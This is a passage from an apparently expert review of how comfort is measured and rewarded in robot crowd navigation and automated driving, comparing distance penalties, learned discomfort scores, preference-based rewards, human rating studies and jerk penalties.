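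These gains are larger than I would expect from a weight of 0.15. Imperfect learning may explain this. During training, the robot is penalized as soon as it approaches someone, but the offsetting reward comes later and is harder to connect with what it did. The wide averaging may also contribute, since it pushes the robot towards the emptier edge of the crowd, and the paper's sample paths show it taking wider arcs around the outside. If imperfect learning is the main cause, better training could shrink the gains. Training an agent with a small direct penalty on C would help settle this, but Soualhi and colleagues did not report doing so.

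### Judging distance by distance

Suppose a designer penalises a robot for coming within 0.2 metres of people and then counts how often it does so. A low count shows that training worked, but not that people were comfortable, because the count would be just as low whether people needed 0.1 metres of space to feel comfortable or 1.5.

In the CrowdNav experiments, Chen and colleagues in Lausanne report a discomfort frequency of 10% for CADRL and 2% to 3% for their own two methods. All three had trained on the penalty that defines this measure, so the figures fairly compare how well each method learned the task. The rule-based planner ORCA scored 0%, but only because the researchers had given it an extra 0.1-metre margin. ORCA also controlled the simulated people, so nobody in the experiment could have felt uncomfortable. The team also demonstrated its robot in the real world but collected no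 ratings.

Soualhi and colleagues use more measures, but three of their five social measures are again based on distance: the closest approach, and the share of time spent within 0.25 and 0.45 metres of people. Any reward term that pushes the robot away from people should improve these three. The other two are time to collision, which the reward does not contain directly, and jerk, which does not depend on distance. Both improved, which is somewhat better evidence that the robot moves differently, but not evidence about what people feel.

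The social measures cover only episodes in which the robot reached its goal, because collisions cut an episode short and distort the averages. This is reasonable for comparing paths, but the comfort figures therefore leave out everyone the robot hit. In the corridor, even with the proxemic reward, 20% to 23% of episodes ended in a collision.

The circularity can also affect the choice of reward. Soualhi and colleagues tried a version of the field aligned with each pedestrian's direction of movement, and dropped it because the round field did better. With the AttnGraph network, the robot spent 11.7% of the time within 0.45 metres of people under the directional field and 6.6% under the round one. But this measure counts 0.45 metres in front of someone the same as 0.45 metres behind, so it is bound to favour a reward that does the same. They also checked whether the robot intruded more in front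 of people or behind them, and found an almost even split under both fields. The directional field had not taught the robot to respect direction, which is a better reason to drop this version of it.

Only human judgments can independently test a comfort measure that supplies both the reward and the evaluation score, as the personal thermal models of Ihianle and colleagues did. Soualhi and colleagues, whose evaluation has the same circularity, name a human preference study and trials on a real robot as future work.

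### Adding the speed of approach

A robot that stands half a metre away and one that comes at you at walking pace are at the same distance for a moment, but few people would find them equally comfortable. Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore stretch the penalty zone along the direction in which a person is moving relative to the robot. In simplified form, the penalty in front of the person is proportional to

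e^(−c[x²/(v + 1)^1.8 + y²(v + 1)^0.2])

where v is the relative speed in m/s, x the distance along that direction, y the distance to the side, and c a constant. Maddumage and colleagues set the constants so that, when neither is moving, the penalty starts at a gap of 0.2 metres, which they call the comfort distance and take over from the older reward.

Suppose the two walk straight at each other at 1.5 m/s each, and both are discs with a radius of half a metre, as in the paper's own example. The penalty then starts when they are 3.2 metres apart and reaches its maximum at 2.5 metres. Maddumage and colleagues chose the exponent 1.8 to put the maximum there because they estimated that people walking at this speed, with a reaction time of half a second, need 2.5 metres between them to stop in time. This estimate concerns physical safety, and someone may start to feel uneasy well before the last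 moment when a collision can be avoided.

The zone gets narrower at the sides as speed increases. At a relative speed of 3 m/s, the formula gives no penalty for passing someone with a gap of 5 centimetres between the discs, whereas the older reward penalises any gap under 20 centimetres. Real bodies are narrower than these discs, so the true gap would be larger, but it seems odd to allow less room at higher speed.

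Maddumage and colleagues tested the reward only in simulation. With 20 simulated people, a robot using one of the Lausanne networks reached its goal in 59% of cases, up from 44% with the distance penalty. With a different network, the success rate fell from 34% to 25%. Time to collision, their only social measure, rose for three of four networks. Soualhi and colleagues tried the same reward with two other networks in the circle, and time to collision rose from 1.75 to 1.94 seconds for one and fell from 1.83 to 1.69 seconds for the other. Nobody rated the robot's behaviour in either study, so it is unclear whether a pedestrian would notice even the improvements.

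### A comfort field from behavioural experiments

The discomfort field in RLSLM has a better claim to represent people. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *RLSLM*, take it from the Social Locomotion Model, which Chen Zhou and colleagues fitted to behavioural experiments in 2022. The discomfort between a robot and a person is

F = (robot's influence × person's influence) / d²

where d is the distance between them. Each influence is the sum of a constant, a term for body size, and a term that is largest when that party faces the other and drops to zero when it faces away. Kou and colleagues then divide F by 10.18, another fitted value, and cap the result at 1.

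With the published parameters, the calculated discomfort when a robot heads straight for a person one metre away is about 0.23 if the person faces the robot and 0.16 if their back is turned. A robot approaching from behind would have to come within about 84 centimetres for discomfort to reach 0.23.

The agent receives a reward for progress towards its goal and loses 1 for each 45-centimetre step, plus half of the total discomfort at that step. (The printed formula adds the discomfort instead of subtracting it, but this is presumably a misprint, since a larger weight on discomfort made the agent keep further away.) The penalty depends on the level of discomfort at each step, not on how it changes, so the agent loses more reward for a long intrusion than for a short one and regains none of it by leaving.

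Kou and colleagues also had 30 students and university staff, aged 18 to 29, rate their comfort in virtual reality on a scale from 1 to 5. Each participant took the place of a stationary person in scenes that had one or three such people, while a virtual agent walked past on a path from RLSLM or from one of two older rule-based planners. Over 49 scenes, RLSLM's mean rating was 4.21, which was 1.12 points above the better of the two planners. It rated highest both in scenes with one person and in scenes with three.

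Of the agents trained on the rewards described here, this is the only one that people rated for comfort, and its lead of more than a point on a five-point scale is large. The reason for the lead is less clear, because the comparison did not include an agent trained on a distance penalty, which might have scored as well if it had kept equally far away. The participants were also standing still and knew that nothing could bump into them.

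Kou and colleagues tested the facing term separately, but measured its effect only on the agent's paths, not on ratings. In 42 scenes with one person, the agent passed in front of the person 5 times with the full field and 23 times without the facing term. Unlike Soualhi's directional field, then, the term changes which side the agent chooses, perhaps because these people stood still and did not keep turning. The path results don't show whether people prefer an agent to pass behind them, where they can't see it, but the ratings could have been used to test this.

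### What distance leaves out

Comfort also depends on the robot's task, which even a field fitted to behaviour leaves out because it uses only positions, headings and speeds. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes robots that travel independently from robots that assist someone, for example by pushing a wheelchair, and from robots that work together with a person to get through a narrow doorway. A wheelchair robot has to stay within arm's reach of its user, so a penalty on closeness to everyone would count the whole journey as discomfort, and the robot could get more reward by leaving the user behind. A designer can exempt the user from the penalty, but the formula then needs an input that identifies the user.

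Urgency probably also changes what people tolerate. Most hospital visitors would forgive a robot for passing too close if it were carrying a defibrillator, but not if it were carrying clean laundry. The rewards above give personal space the same weight in both cases. Sigal and colleagues add that ideas of personal space may differ between a pavement and an open square, between indoors and outdoors, and with the time of day and the speed of foot traffic.

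Groups are harder, because the space between people can belong to them jointly. Soualhi and colleagues do not model groups explicitly, but point out that overlapping fields raise the penalty between people who stand close together. If two people are 1.6 metres apart, each contributes about 0.30 at the midpoint, and the sum is 0.59, well above the 0.42 that one person produces at 0.45 metres. This discourages the robot from cutting between two friends in conversation, but the sum is the same for two strangers standing back to back, who might not care if a robot went between them.

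## Robot navigation measures tested against people's ratings

Measures of considerate robot navigation are usually based on a plausible hunch, for example that people dislike having a robot close to them. Two recent studies compared many such measures with people's ratings of the same robot runs. In both, the robot's distance from people was related to the ratings, but no single hand-written measure came close to predicting them.

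### Eleven measures and 24 robot runs

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, used motion-capture cameras to record a wheeled robot and the people around it in a four-by-five-metre laboratory. They set up eight scenarios, including a corridor where someone walks towards the robot, a blind turn, and a "curious person" who follows the robot and gets in its way. The robot ran each scenario three times with different control settings, which the researchers expected to range from inconsiderate to considerate.

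They calculated 11 measures for every run. Four concern ordinary navigation: time to goal, path length, average speed and total change in heading. Five concern distance: the average distance to the nearest person and the share of time the robot spent in each of Hall's four zones. The other two are versions of "social work", which adds up the forces that push people and robots away from each other in a standard crowd model.

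Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France then watched overhead animations of the runs. They rated each run from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness, and how well the robot adjusted its path in advance to avoid people. None of the ratings directly measured comfort or perceived safety. Friendliness comes closest, since the survey defined it by how much the robot disturbs people socially.

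To see whether the measures and the ratings divide the runs in the same way, Trepella and colleagues used K-means, an algorithm that sorts similar items into groups. They sorted the 24 runs into two groups by their ratings, and again by their measures. They then compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index:

index = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of pairs of runs on which the two groupings agree, meaning that both put the two runs in the same group or both put them in different groups. E is the share expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

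With all 11 measures, the index was −0.04. The researchers then tried all 2,047 possible subsets of the measures, and the best one scored 0.54. It consisted of average speed, social work per second, average distance to the nearest person, and the shares of time spent in the intimate and personal zones.

If the two groups are about the same size, a score of 0.54 means that the two groupings agree on 21 of the 24 runs, and −0.04 means that they agree on 13. These counts follow from the formula, and the paper doesn't give them. The lowest possible count is 12, because it doesn't matter which group is called which.

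The full set may have done badly because K-means gives every measure equal weight, including those that people ignore. The scaling could also have hurt, because within each scenario the run that did best on a measure got a 1 and the other two got less, while the ratings kept their absolute level. If people disliked all three runs in a narrow passage, all three ratings would be low, but the best run on each measure would still get a 1.

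### Picking the best of 2,047 subsets

The 0.54 overstates the agreement because Trepella and colleagues chose the subset and scored it on the same 24 runs. If the measures were unrelated to the ratings and the runs were grouped by coin toss, a single grouping would match the ratings on 21 or more runs about once in 3,600 attempts. With 2,047 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such match is about 43%, and the chance of at least one match on 20 or more runs is 96%.

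The real subsets share measures, so they amount to far fewer than 2,047 independent attempts, and luck alone would produce a score of 0.54 less often than if they were independent. But the search is clearly biased towards lucky subsets. The next best subsets scored 0.42, 0.42 and 0.31, and assuming equal groups, each drop in score corresponds to a difference of one run.

A fairer test would pick the best subset on seven scenarios, score it on the eighth, and repeat until each scenario had been held out once. Trepella and colleagues did not report a test on held-out runs. They acknowledge the small sample and recommend the measures only for preliminary screening, with surveys as the final test.

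Two of their other analyses use the same 24 runs but don't depend on a single subset that may have scored well by chance. First, they added up the index over all the subsets for each measure. The leading measures were time in the intimate zone, average distance to the nearest person, time in the personal zone, average speed and time to goal. Second, they correlated each measure with each rating separately. Distance and the zone shares correlated with unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight, while speed correlated only with foresight. Social work, the most elaborate measure, had no strong correlation with any rating. About two of the 44 pairs would pass a 5% significance test by chance, but the distance measures correlated with the ratings too consistently for chance to explain the results.

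Smoothness was the exception. The researchers expected total change of heading to capture it, but only time to goal correlated with it well enough to meet their criteria. A robot that keeps stopping and starting on a straight line moves jerkily but hardly changes its heading. None of the 11 measures includes acceleration.

It is also unclear how closely any measure could have matched the ratings. Trepella and colleagues show that average ratings differed between the three runs in every scenario, and they conclude that the survey is a robust benchmark. With 70 raters, however, even a slight average preference can be statistically significant. They do not report how much the raters agreed with each other, and that agreement limits how well any measure can predict the ratings.

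### A score learned from 4,402 ratings

In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict people's ratings and called the resulting score SN26. They started with 4,427 robot trajectories, 182 real and the rest simulated, all in rooms six to ten metres across. They made further versions by removing walls.

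Raters watched each trajectory from above, with a short description of the robot's task beside it, and moved a slider from "extremely bad" (0) through "fair" (0.5) to "extremely good" (1). The final dataset has 4,402 rated trajectories.

The network is recurrent, so it processes a trajectory one time step at a time and carries a summary forward. At each step it receives three kinds of input. The first is the robot's position, speed and acceleration relative to its goal. The second is a set of hand-written measures, such as collisions, distances to people and time to collision. The third describes the task. The researchers had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the task description and rate the task from 0 to 100 on ten properties, including its urgency and how justified bumping into a person would be. After the last step, the network converts its summary into a score between 0 and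 1.

On 211 test trajectories, SN26 agreed with the raters far better than any single measure did:

| Measure | Pearson correlation with ratings | Spearman correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.797 | 0.684 |
| Largest number of people within 0.4 m | −0.415 | −0.420 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 | −0.374 |
| Robot reaches its goal | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Intrusions within 0.4 m of people | −0.316 | −0.422 |
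| Smallest time to collision | 0.121 | 0.313 |
| Total change of heading | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Smallest distance to people | 0.009 | 0.397 |

In the last row, the rank correlation is moderate because people tended to give higher ratings when the robot stayed farther away, but a straight line through the data is almost flat. Perhaps an extra metre helps when the robot is close but not when it is already across the room. A few very large distances could also produce this pattern. Either way, a reward that grows in proportion to distance would match these ratings poorly. Total change of heading was nearly useless for predicting ratings here too.

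SN26 outperforms the other measures in the table partly because it combines most of them. The network is trained with those measures as inputs, and the table compares its output with each measure alone. An ordinary regression on the same measures would show how much the network itself adds, but the researchers don't report one.

Disagreement among raters limits how well any proxy can correlate with their scores, and 0.797 is probably not far from that limit. A correlation this high is possible only if two raters' scores correlate at about 0.64 or more. The researchers also had many people rate the same 15 control trajectories, which they kept out of training. SN26's error against the average scores for these trajectories was 0.053 on the slider's scale, compared with 0.160 on the test set. Much of the test-set error is therefore probably noise in individual ratings.

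### What happens to raters who disagree

Of the 49 people who took part, the final dataset includes only 22. The number of scores fell from 6,481 to 4,402.

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues excluded people who had not rated all the control trajectories, who contradicted themselves when they saw five of those trajectories a second time, or whose ratings differed too much from the average. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, requiring at least 0.1 between a person's first and second ratings and at least 0.2 between a person's ratings and the average.

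Removing people who contradict themselves is easy to defend, since their scores carry little information about anything. Removing people who disagree with the majority is riskier, because a consistent dissenter may simply feel differently. Suppose one person in five is frightened of robots and rates a pass at one metre 0.2, while everyone else rates it 0.8. The average is 0.68. If the filter removes the frightened fifth, the average becomes 0.8, and an agent trained on it would treat the pass as very good. Yet the frightened people are the ones a comfort term most needs to protect. (Projects that collect ratings of language models' safety face the same choice.)

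The filter was lenient, and the discarded raters may have been careless rather than frightened. Their scores could help show which, since they probably hold a minority view if they agree with one another and were probably guessing if they agree with nobody. The test ratings also come from the 22 people who passed the filter, so the main result, 0.797, measures how well SN26 predicts those raters. Its agreement with all 49 would almost certainly be lower.

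### Hospital, fire and office

Distance penalties are the same for an urgent errand and a trivial one, and the task descriptions were meant to fix this. To test whether SN26 scores such errands differently, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues simulated a robot passing one or three people on 101 paths, at four speeds from 0.2 to 1.6 m/s. They scored each run under four task descriptions, in which the robot carries laboratory samples of a deadly virus, looks for a fire extinguisher after detecting a fire, records who is in an office, or delivers fragile objects in a hospital.

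In the fire context, the slowest runs scored close to zero on every path, and passing near people lowered the score less than in the other contexts. In the hospital and laboratory contexts, high speed and paths close to a person lowered the score more. Being slow lowered the office robot's score less than the others'. These differences are sensible, but nobody rated these particular runs, and the researchers judged the scores by their own expectations.

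Their ablation, in which they removed one group of inputs at a time, gives a less encouraging picture of context:

| Inputs removed | Average error on the test set |
|---|---|
| None | 0.160 |
| Intrusions into people's space | 0.191 |
| Collisions | 0.190 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.190 |
| Distances to people, objects and walls | 0.173 |
| Task importance, comfort and predictability | 0.165 |
| Task urgency and preferred speed | 0.162 |
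| Task risk and related properties | 0.161 |

Predictions were almost as good without the urgency inputs. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent answers from the language model. Overlap between the groups of inputs could be another reason, since a network without the urgency inputs can still infer that a fire is urgent from the task's importance and risk. They did not report removing all three groups at once, which would be necessary to measure the value of context as a whole.

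The ablation also shows that SN26 predicts how people judge a whole run, including whether the robot succeeds. Reaching the goal mattered about as much as not hitting anything, because raters gave each run a single score. A robot that waits in a corner until time runs out may disturb nobody and still get a low score. This is reasonable for comparing robots, but the score can't simply replace a comfort term in a reward function, because adding it to a task reward would count success twice.

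Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest using such a score for reinforcement learning, but did not try this in their study. No one has therefore tested whether a policy trained on SN26 would please the people whose ratings it predicts. Training would push the robot towards unusual trajectories with high scores, and the 0.797 result is little evidence of how people would rate those trajectories.

### A learned discomfort model as a reward

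An earlier project by some of the same researchers did train a policy on a learned score. *SocNavGym* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) is a simulator that offers a choice of two rewards. One is a hand-written penalty that starts at a distance of 0.6 metres. The other uses SNGNN-v2, a network trained on people's opinions of robots in social settings. At each step the network gives a score between 0 (extreme disturbance) and 1 (none), and the robot receives a penalty proportional to 1 minus that score. The score depends partly on which way people face and whether they are talking to one another, so a robot can lose reward for cutting between two people in conversation even if it stays out of their personal space.

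Kapoor and colleagues trained one agent on each reward in three simulated settings, then ran 100 test episodes per agent and setting. In the second setting, a room with seven people, the results were:

| | Hand-written penalty | Learned discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ran out of time | 50% | 8% |
| Episodes with a collision with a person | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes with any collision | 2% | 12% |
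| Time spent outside everyone's personal space | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| Average closest distance to a person | 1.46 m | 1.92 m |
| Total learned discomfort | −17.8 | −4.6 |

They conclude that the learned reward leads to better social behaviour. In this setting, whether it does depends on the measure. The agent with the learned reward reached its goal far more often, but it hit six people in 100 episodes, while the other agent hit none. The two agents differed most in learned discomfort, which one of them had trained to reduce. In the third setting, the learned reward did better on most measures. Collisions of any kind fell from 13% to 1%, and each agent hit a person once.

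Another weakness of the comparison is that the hand-written reward gives credit for progress towards the goal only while the robot is more than 0.6 metres from everyone, whereas the learned reward gives it at every step that doesn't end the episode. An agent could therefore do better with the learned reward even if the discomfort network were useless. In all three settings, the agent trained with the learned reward also did better on the hand-written penalty than the agent trained with that penalty. The agent trained with the hand-written penalty is therefore a poor benchmark, because it had apparently not learned its own task well.

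Kapoor and colleagues based the discomfort network on people's opinions, but they never showed those people the resulting policies and evaluated them only with computed measures. A pedestrian might prefer the agent that gets stuck to the one that sometimes runs into people.

### Policies trained on people's choices

Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, also asked people about the trained robot. Their method, FAPL, has no hand-written distance penalty. Ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, compared pairs of clips of about 15 seconds each and chose the better one or called them equal. A network learned a reward for every step from 1,500 such comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the sum of each clip's rewards as its score.

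FAPL is called "active" because it chooses which pairs of clips raters compare. If the current reward model scores two clips 5 and 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 98%, so the rater's answer would probably add little information. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.9, the predicted chance is only 52%, and the answer is more informative. FAPL selects pairs with close scores. The clips came from an agent that had explored widely and from 500 runs in which the authors steered the robot by keyboard, so that raters had both good and bad behaviour to compare.

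In simulation with ten people, the FAPL robot spent 2.5% of its time within 0.3 metres of someone. SARL, one of the Lausanne networks trained on the 0.2-metre penalty, spent 17.2%. The 0.3-metre threshold puts SARL at a disadvantage because its reward has no penalty between 0.2 and 0.3 metres, but the FAPL reward contains no distance threshold. The people who compared the clips evidently preferred robots that kept away.

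Wang and colleagues then had ten other participants walk around the real robot in an open space, in two groups and three scenarios. The participants rated comfort and naturalness after each test, without knowing which policy was running. Those who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot clearly preferred FAPL on both. The rest gave all the policies similar, middling scores for comfort, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lack of direct experience.

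In interviews, participants praised FAPL for turning early to give them room and complained that SARL kept stopping suddenly. One said the stops made them "a little nervous and annoyed". Some of these complaints may be due to the test equipment, because the researchers protected the hardware by making the robot stop whenever a policy commanded a turn of more than 90 degrees. SARL's sharp turns were a fault, but participants experienced them as abrupt halts, which a different robot might not have made. The split by closeness also complicates the comparison, since a policy that keeps its distance changes who ends up in the close group.

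Even so, the other learned rewards lack this kind of evidence. A similar project, *NaviSTAR* (2023), learned its reward from 5,000 comparisons and also had eight participants rate the result in real-world tests.

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2020) needed far fewer comparisons in *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference* because they kept the form of the reward fixed. They trained one policy that could work with many settings, including the size of the penalty for a short time to collision and the robot's top speed. Five people then chose between simulated runs of a robot delivering drinks in a café. After 100 choices, the method selected a large penalty that starts when a collision is 3.5 seconds away and a top speed of 1.04 m/s.

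The same five people preferred this setting to random ones in 27 of 30 new simulated pairs, and in 28 of 30 pairs of videos of a real robot in a café. Random settings are a weak baseline, though, and the five had agreed beforehand on what a good robot should do. The experiment shows that the method can find what a small group wants and that the preference carries over from simulation to video, but it doesn't show how the café's customers would feel.

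### Watching from above and sharing the room

Both of the large rating studies used views from above. Trepella and colleagues defend this by citing earlier work in which such animations focused people's attention on speed and relative distance. That is a drawback for testing distance measures. If viewers can see little except positions and movement, they can base their ratings on little else, and distance will look like a better proxy than it is in a room. The researchers concede that an animation leaves out the psychological effect of being near the robot.

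An animation also hides physical facts. Choi's five participants found it hard to judge speed and closeness in the simulator, so the researchers displayed numbers beside the picture, including the time to collision and a running penalty score. The participants may have partly compared these numbers. In the FAPL experiment, the robot's sudden stops were loud enough that even people far away noticed them and gave the robot lower ratings for naturalness.

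The Turin team later collected ratings in person for *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026). Thirty people walked around the same type of robot in versions of the same eight scenarios. The team ran each scenario five times with each of eight control methods, for a total of 320 runs. Participants rated safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight from 1 to 5.

In the two scenarios the paper examines most closely, a corridor and a crossing, the control methods that kept more distance on average generally felt safer too. The rank correlation across the eight methods is about 0.8 in both. In the other five scenarios with safety ratings, it is 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4, the last in a crossing with people coming from both sides. (The paper doesn't report these correlations; they are calculated from its tables.) In that crossing, the method with the largest average distance (0.94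 metres) had the lowest safety rating (1.9), while the method with the smallest (0.64 metres) was rated 3.7.

Each correlation is based on only eight methods, and some of the averages come from about five ratings, so the differences between scenarios may be partly noise. However, the survey's definition of safety mentions intrusion into personal space, so a participant who took it literally would have rated distance, which should have raised all of these correlations.

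In the narrow turn, participants gave the method that stayed farthest from people, at 0.83 metres on average, 1.0 for naturalness, the lowest possible score. It kept that distance partly by stopping in the middle of the turn when someone appeared, and it reached its goal in one run out of five. Participants gave a method that kept only 0.50 metres away 3.9 for naturalness, and also rated it slightly higher for safety, at 4.0 against 3.6. Of the differences in the human ratings, only the one in naturalness remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Rewarding an agent for distance alone would push it towards the behaviour that people rated least natural.

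Heading changes failed to match people's ratings in person, much as they had in the animations. In the first crossing scenario, the cautious method turned less than a third as much as the method that turned most, but it scored 1.3 for naturalness, against 2.5 for the other method, because it stuttered.

The team had also planned to include policies trained by reinforcement learning. Most of those trained with social costs performed poorly in the real world, and the popular Lausanne model made only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer. All 320 runs therefore used conventional control methods, so the ratings can test the measures but not the policies that others have trained using those measures.

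Even in-person robot studies can produce conflicting results. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) reports an experiment at two sites with different robots. At the site with the smaller robot, people moved more smoothly and directly and got more done, but they reported more discomfort. The researchers suspect that people ignored the small robot and reached around it, so it got stuck near their goals and kept blocking them. However, they can't separate the effect of the robot's size from other differences between the sites. Judging comfort by how smoothly people moved would have ranked the two sites in the wrong order.

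Virtual reality is a compromise that puts people at eye level with the robot without any danger. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022), participants wore a headset to demonstrate how they wanted a robot to move around them, and a controller learned from this. In virtual reality, they rated the learned controller above two standard ones, although they always saw it last. When they later met the real robot, they gave it 4.5 out of 5 for comfort and the same score for how natural the transition from the virtual robot felt. They didn't try the other two controllers in real life, so we don't know whether they would have ranked the three the same way there.

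A headset also lets researchers ask for ratings during the encounter. In *Towards Inferring Users' Impressions of Robot Performance in Navigation Scenarios*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) had a simulated robot guide people through a virtual warehouse. The simulation paused at random moments so that participants could rate how competent, clear and surprising the robot's behaviour had been. The dataset contains 2,964 ratings from 60 people, each covering the preceding eight seconds. These ratings are much closer to the step-by-step signal that reinforcement learning needs than one score for a whole run. They also come from the person the robot is guiding, who may judge it differently from someone watching from above.

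Zhang and colleagues wanted to predict these impressions from people's non-verbal behaviour, as a cheaper substitute for surveys. If the predictions are good enough, a robot could adjust its behaviour while someone follows it, without asking them anything. According to *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026), researchers had so far used perceived competence mainly to evaluate robots, not to guide their behaviour in real time. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) aims to change the robot's behaviour when a follower thinks it is doing badly. It uses the competence and clarity ratings from the warehouse but leaves out surprise, because that rating doesn't distinguish pleasant surprise from unpleasant surprise.

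## Acceleration and jerk as stand-ins for passenger comfort

Designers usually represent passenger comfort by acceleration and jerk because passengers in a self-driving car feel the driving mainly as forces on the body. Unlike someone near a robot, they also can't step away from motion they dislike.

A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at a steady 2 m/s² stops in about seven seconds and 48 metres. The seat and belt slow the passenger at the same rate. For a 70-kilogram person, this takes a force of 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase. Braking at 4 m/s² doubles the force.

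Jerk measures how quickly that force builds. If the car takes one second to reach 2 m/s², the jerk is 2 m/s³ and the passenger has time to tense her neck. If it takes a fifth of a second, the jerk is 10 m/s³ and her head tips forward.

Acceleration and jerk are easy to calculate from the car's speed at each step, and the comfort sub-score in NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving software, relies on them. However, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found no established standard of comfort for driving rewards. Some of the rewards reviewed penalise acceleration, some penalise jerk and some penalise sharp steering, while nine of the papers reviewed leave comfort out.

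### Three penalties for jerk

*Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent to follow another car, using 1,341 recordings of drivers on a Californian freeway. The comfort term in its reward is −jerk²/3600. *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car-following* (Shi, Ai and colleagues, 2022) uses the same term. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) penalises jerk only at 2 m/s³ or above. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) takes its measures from Zhu's group but does not divide the squared jerk.

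These terms take very different amounts off the reward in a single step:

| Comfort term | Jerk of 1 m/s³ | 2 m/s³ | 4 m/s³ | 6 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −jerk²/3600 (Zhu, Shi) | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| −0.05 × jerk, from 2 m/s³ (Hu) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| −jerk² (Braoui) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 36 |

Zhu and colleagues divided squared jerk by 3600, a number based on the sampling interval and acceleration range of their data, not on passenger comfort. Their data had readings every 0.1 seconds, and acceleration stayed between −3 and 3 m/s². The largest possible jerk was therefore 6/0.1 = 60 m/s³, and dividing by 60² keeps the penalty between 0 and 1. With one reading per second, the same method would have given 36. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) still scales jerk by its largest possible value in its reward.

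Real driving covers very little of that range. Jerk in the human recordings stayed within about 10 m/s³, where the penalty is 0.028. At 4 m/s³, the penalty is 16/3600, or about 0.004.

In Shi's reward, the safety term is log(TTC/4) whenever the time to collision (TTC) is below four seconds. If the logarithm is natural, a step at a TTC of two seconds incurs a penalty of 0.69, as much as 156 steps with a jerk of 4 m/s³. One step with that jerk incurs the same penalty as a step at a TTC of 3.98 seconds. Comfort is therefore nearly irrelevant wherever it conflicts with safety, even though all the weights are 1.

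Few passengers would object to that, but efficiency also outweighs comfort. Both papers reward the car for following at a typical human time gap, with the highest reward at about 1.26 seconds. A gap of two seconds lowers the reward by 0.28 per step, as much as a jerk of 32 m/s³ does. In principle, the agent should accept violent changes in acceleration to close a gap that most passengers would not mind.

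Zhu's trained agent nevertheless drove smoothly, with jerk within 5 m/s³. Steady following already earns nearly the full reward, so the agent may have gained little by driving any other way. Training a second agent without the jerk term would show how much the term contributed, but Zhu and colleagues did not train one. They concluded from jerk alone that their agent drives more comfortably than people do.

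That comparison may also make the agent look better than it is. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) warns that small errors in recorded positions inflate the jerk calculated for human drivers. Zhu and colleagues used a cleaned version of their data, which should reduce the problem.

Hu's penalty carries more weight. Driving at the speed limit earns 1.5 per step, so a jerk of 4 m/s³ reduces the reward as much as slowing down by 13% of the limit. As printed, however, the formula uses the signed value of jerk, so braking suddenly, which produces negative jerk, would earn a reward. The agent could keep that reward by releasing the pedal gently. The signed value is probably a misprint, since the text describes a penalty.

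In Braoui's reward, the penalty for discomfort can exceed the penalty for breaking a traffic law. A car that is accelerating at 1 m/s² and brakes at 3 m/s² one second later has a jerk of −4 m/s³ and receives a penalty of 16. The penalty for running a red light, or failing to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing, is 10. The reward also penalises a short time to collision with the stop line, which may be why the car brakes in time. Braoui and colleagues report no collisions in 25 simulated test runs and an average jerk of 0.2 m/s³. They give no jerk figure for their fast-driving agent, so it is unclear how much smoother the penalty made the ride.

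### What people report when a seat moves

*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology on how acceleration and jerk affect comfort. Twenty-three staff and students sat with their eyes closed in the front half of a Toyota Yaris, mounted on a platform that made 136 short movements forwards, backwards and to either side. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³.

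After each movement, participants rated their discomfort numerically, with an average movement set at 100. At the end, they matched numbers to seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible", which let the researchers put everyone's ratings on one scale.

Discomfort rose with acceleration, and how steeply it rose depended on the direction. Jerk had the opposite effect to the one that reward designers assume, as participants found movements with higher jerk more comfortable. (One sentence in the abstract says that longer movements, which had lower jerk, caused less discomfort. It contradicts the main finding and is probably a slip.)

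This may be because participants preferred to be moved less. Each movement accelerated the seat one way and then the other, so at a given peak acceleration, higher jerk meant a shorter movement. With a smooth wave peaking at 1.1 m/s², a jerk of 8 m/s³ gives a movement that lasts 0.86 seconds and shifts the seat by 13 centimetres, while 15 m/s³ gives one of 0.46 seconds and 4 centimetres.

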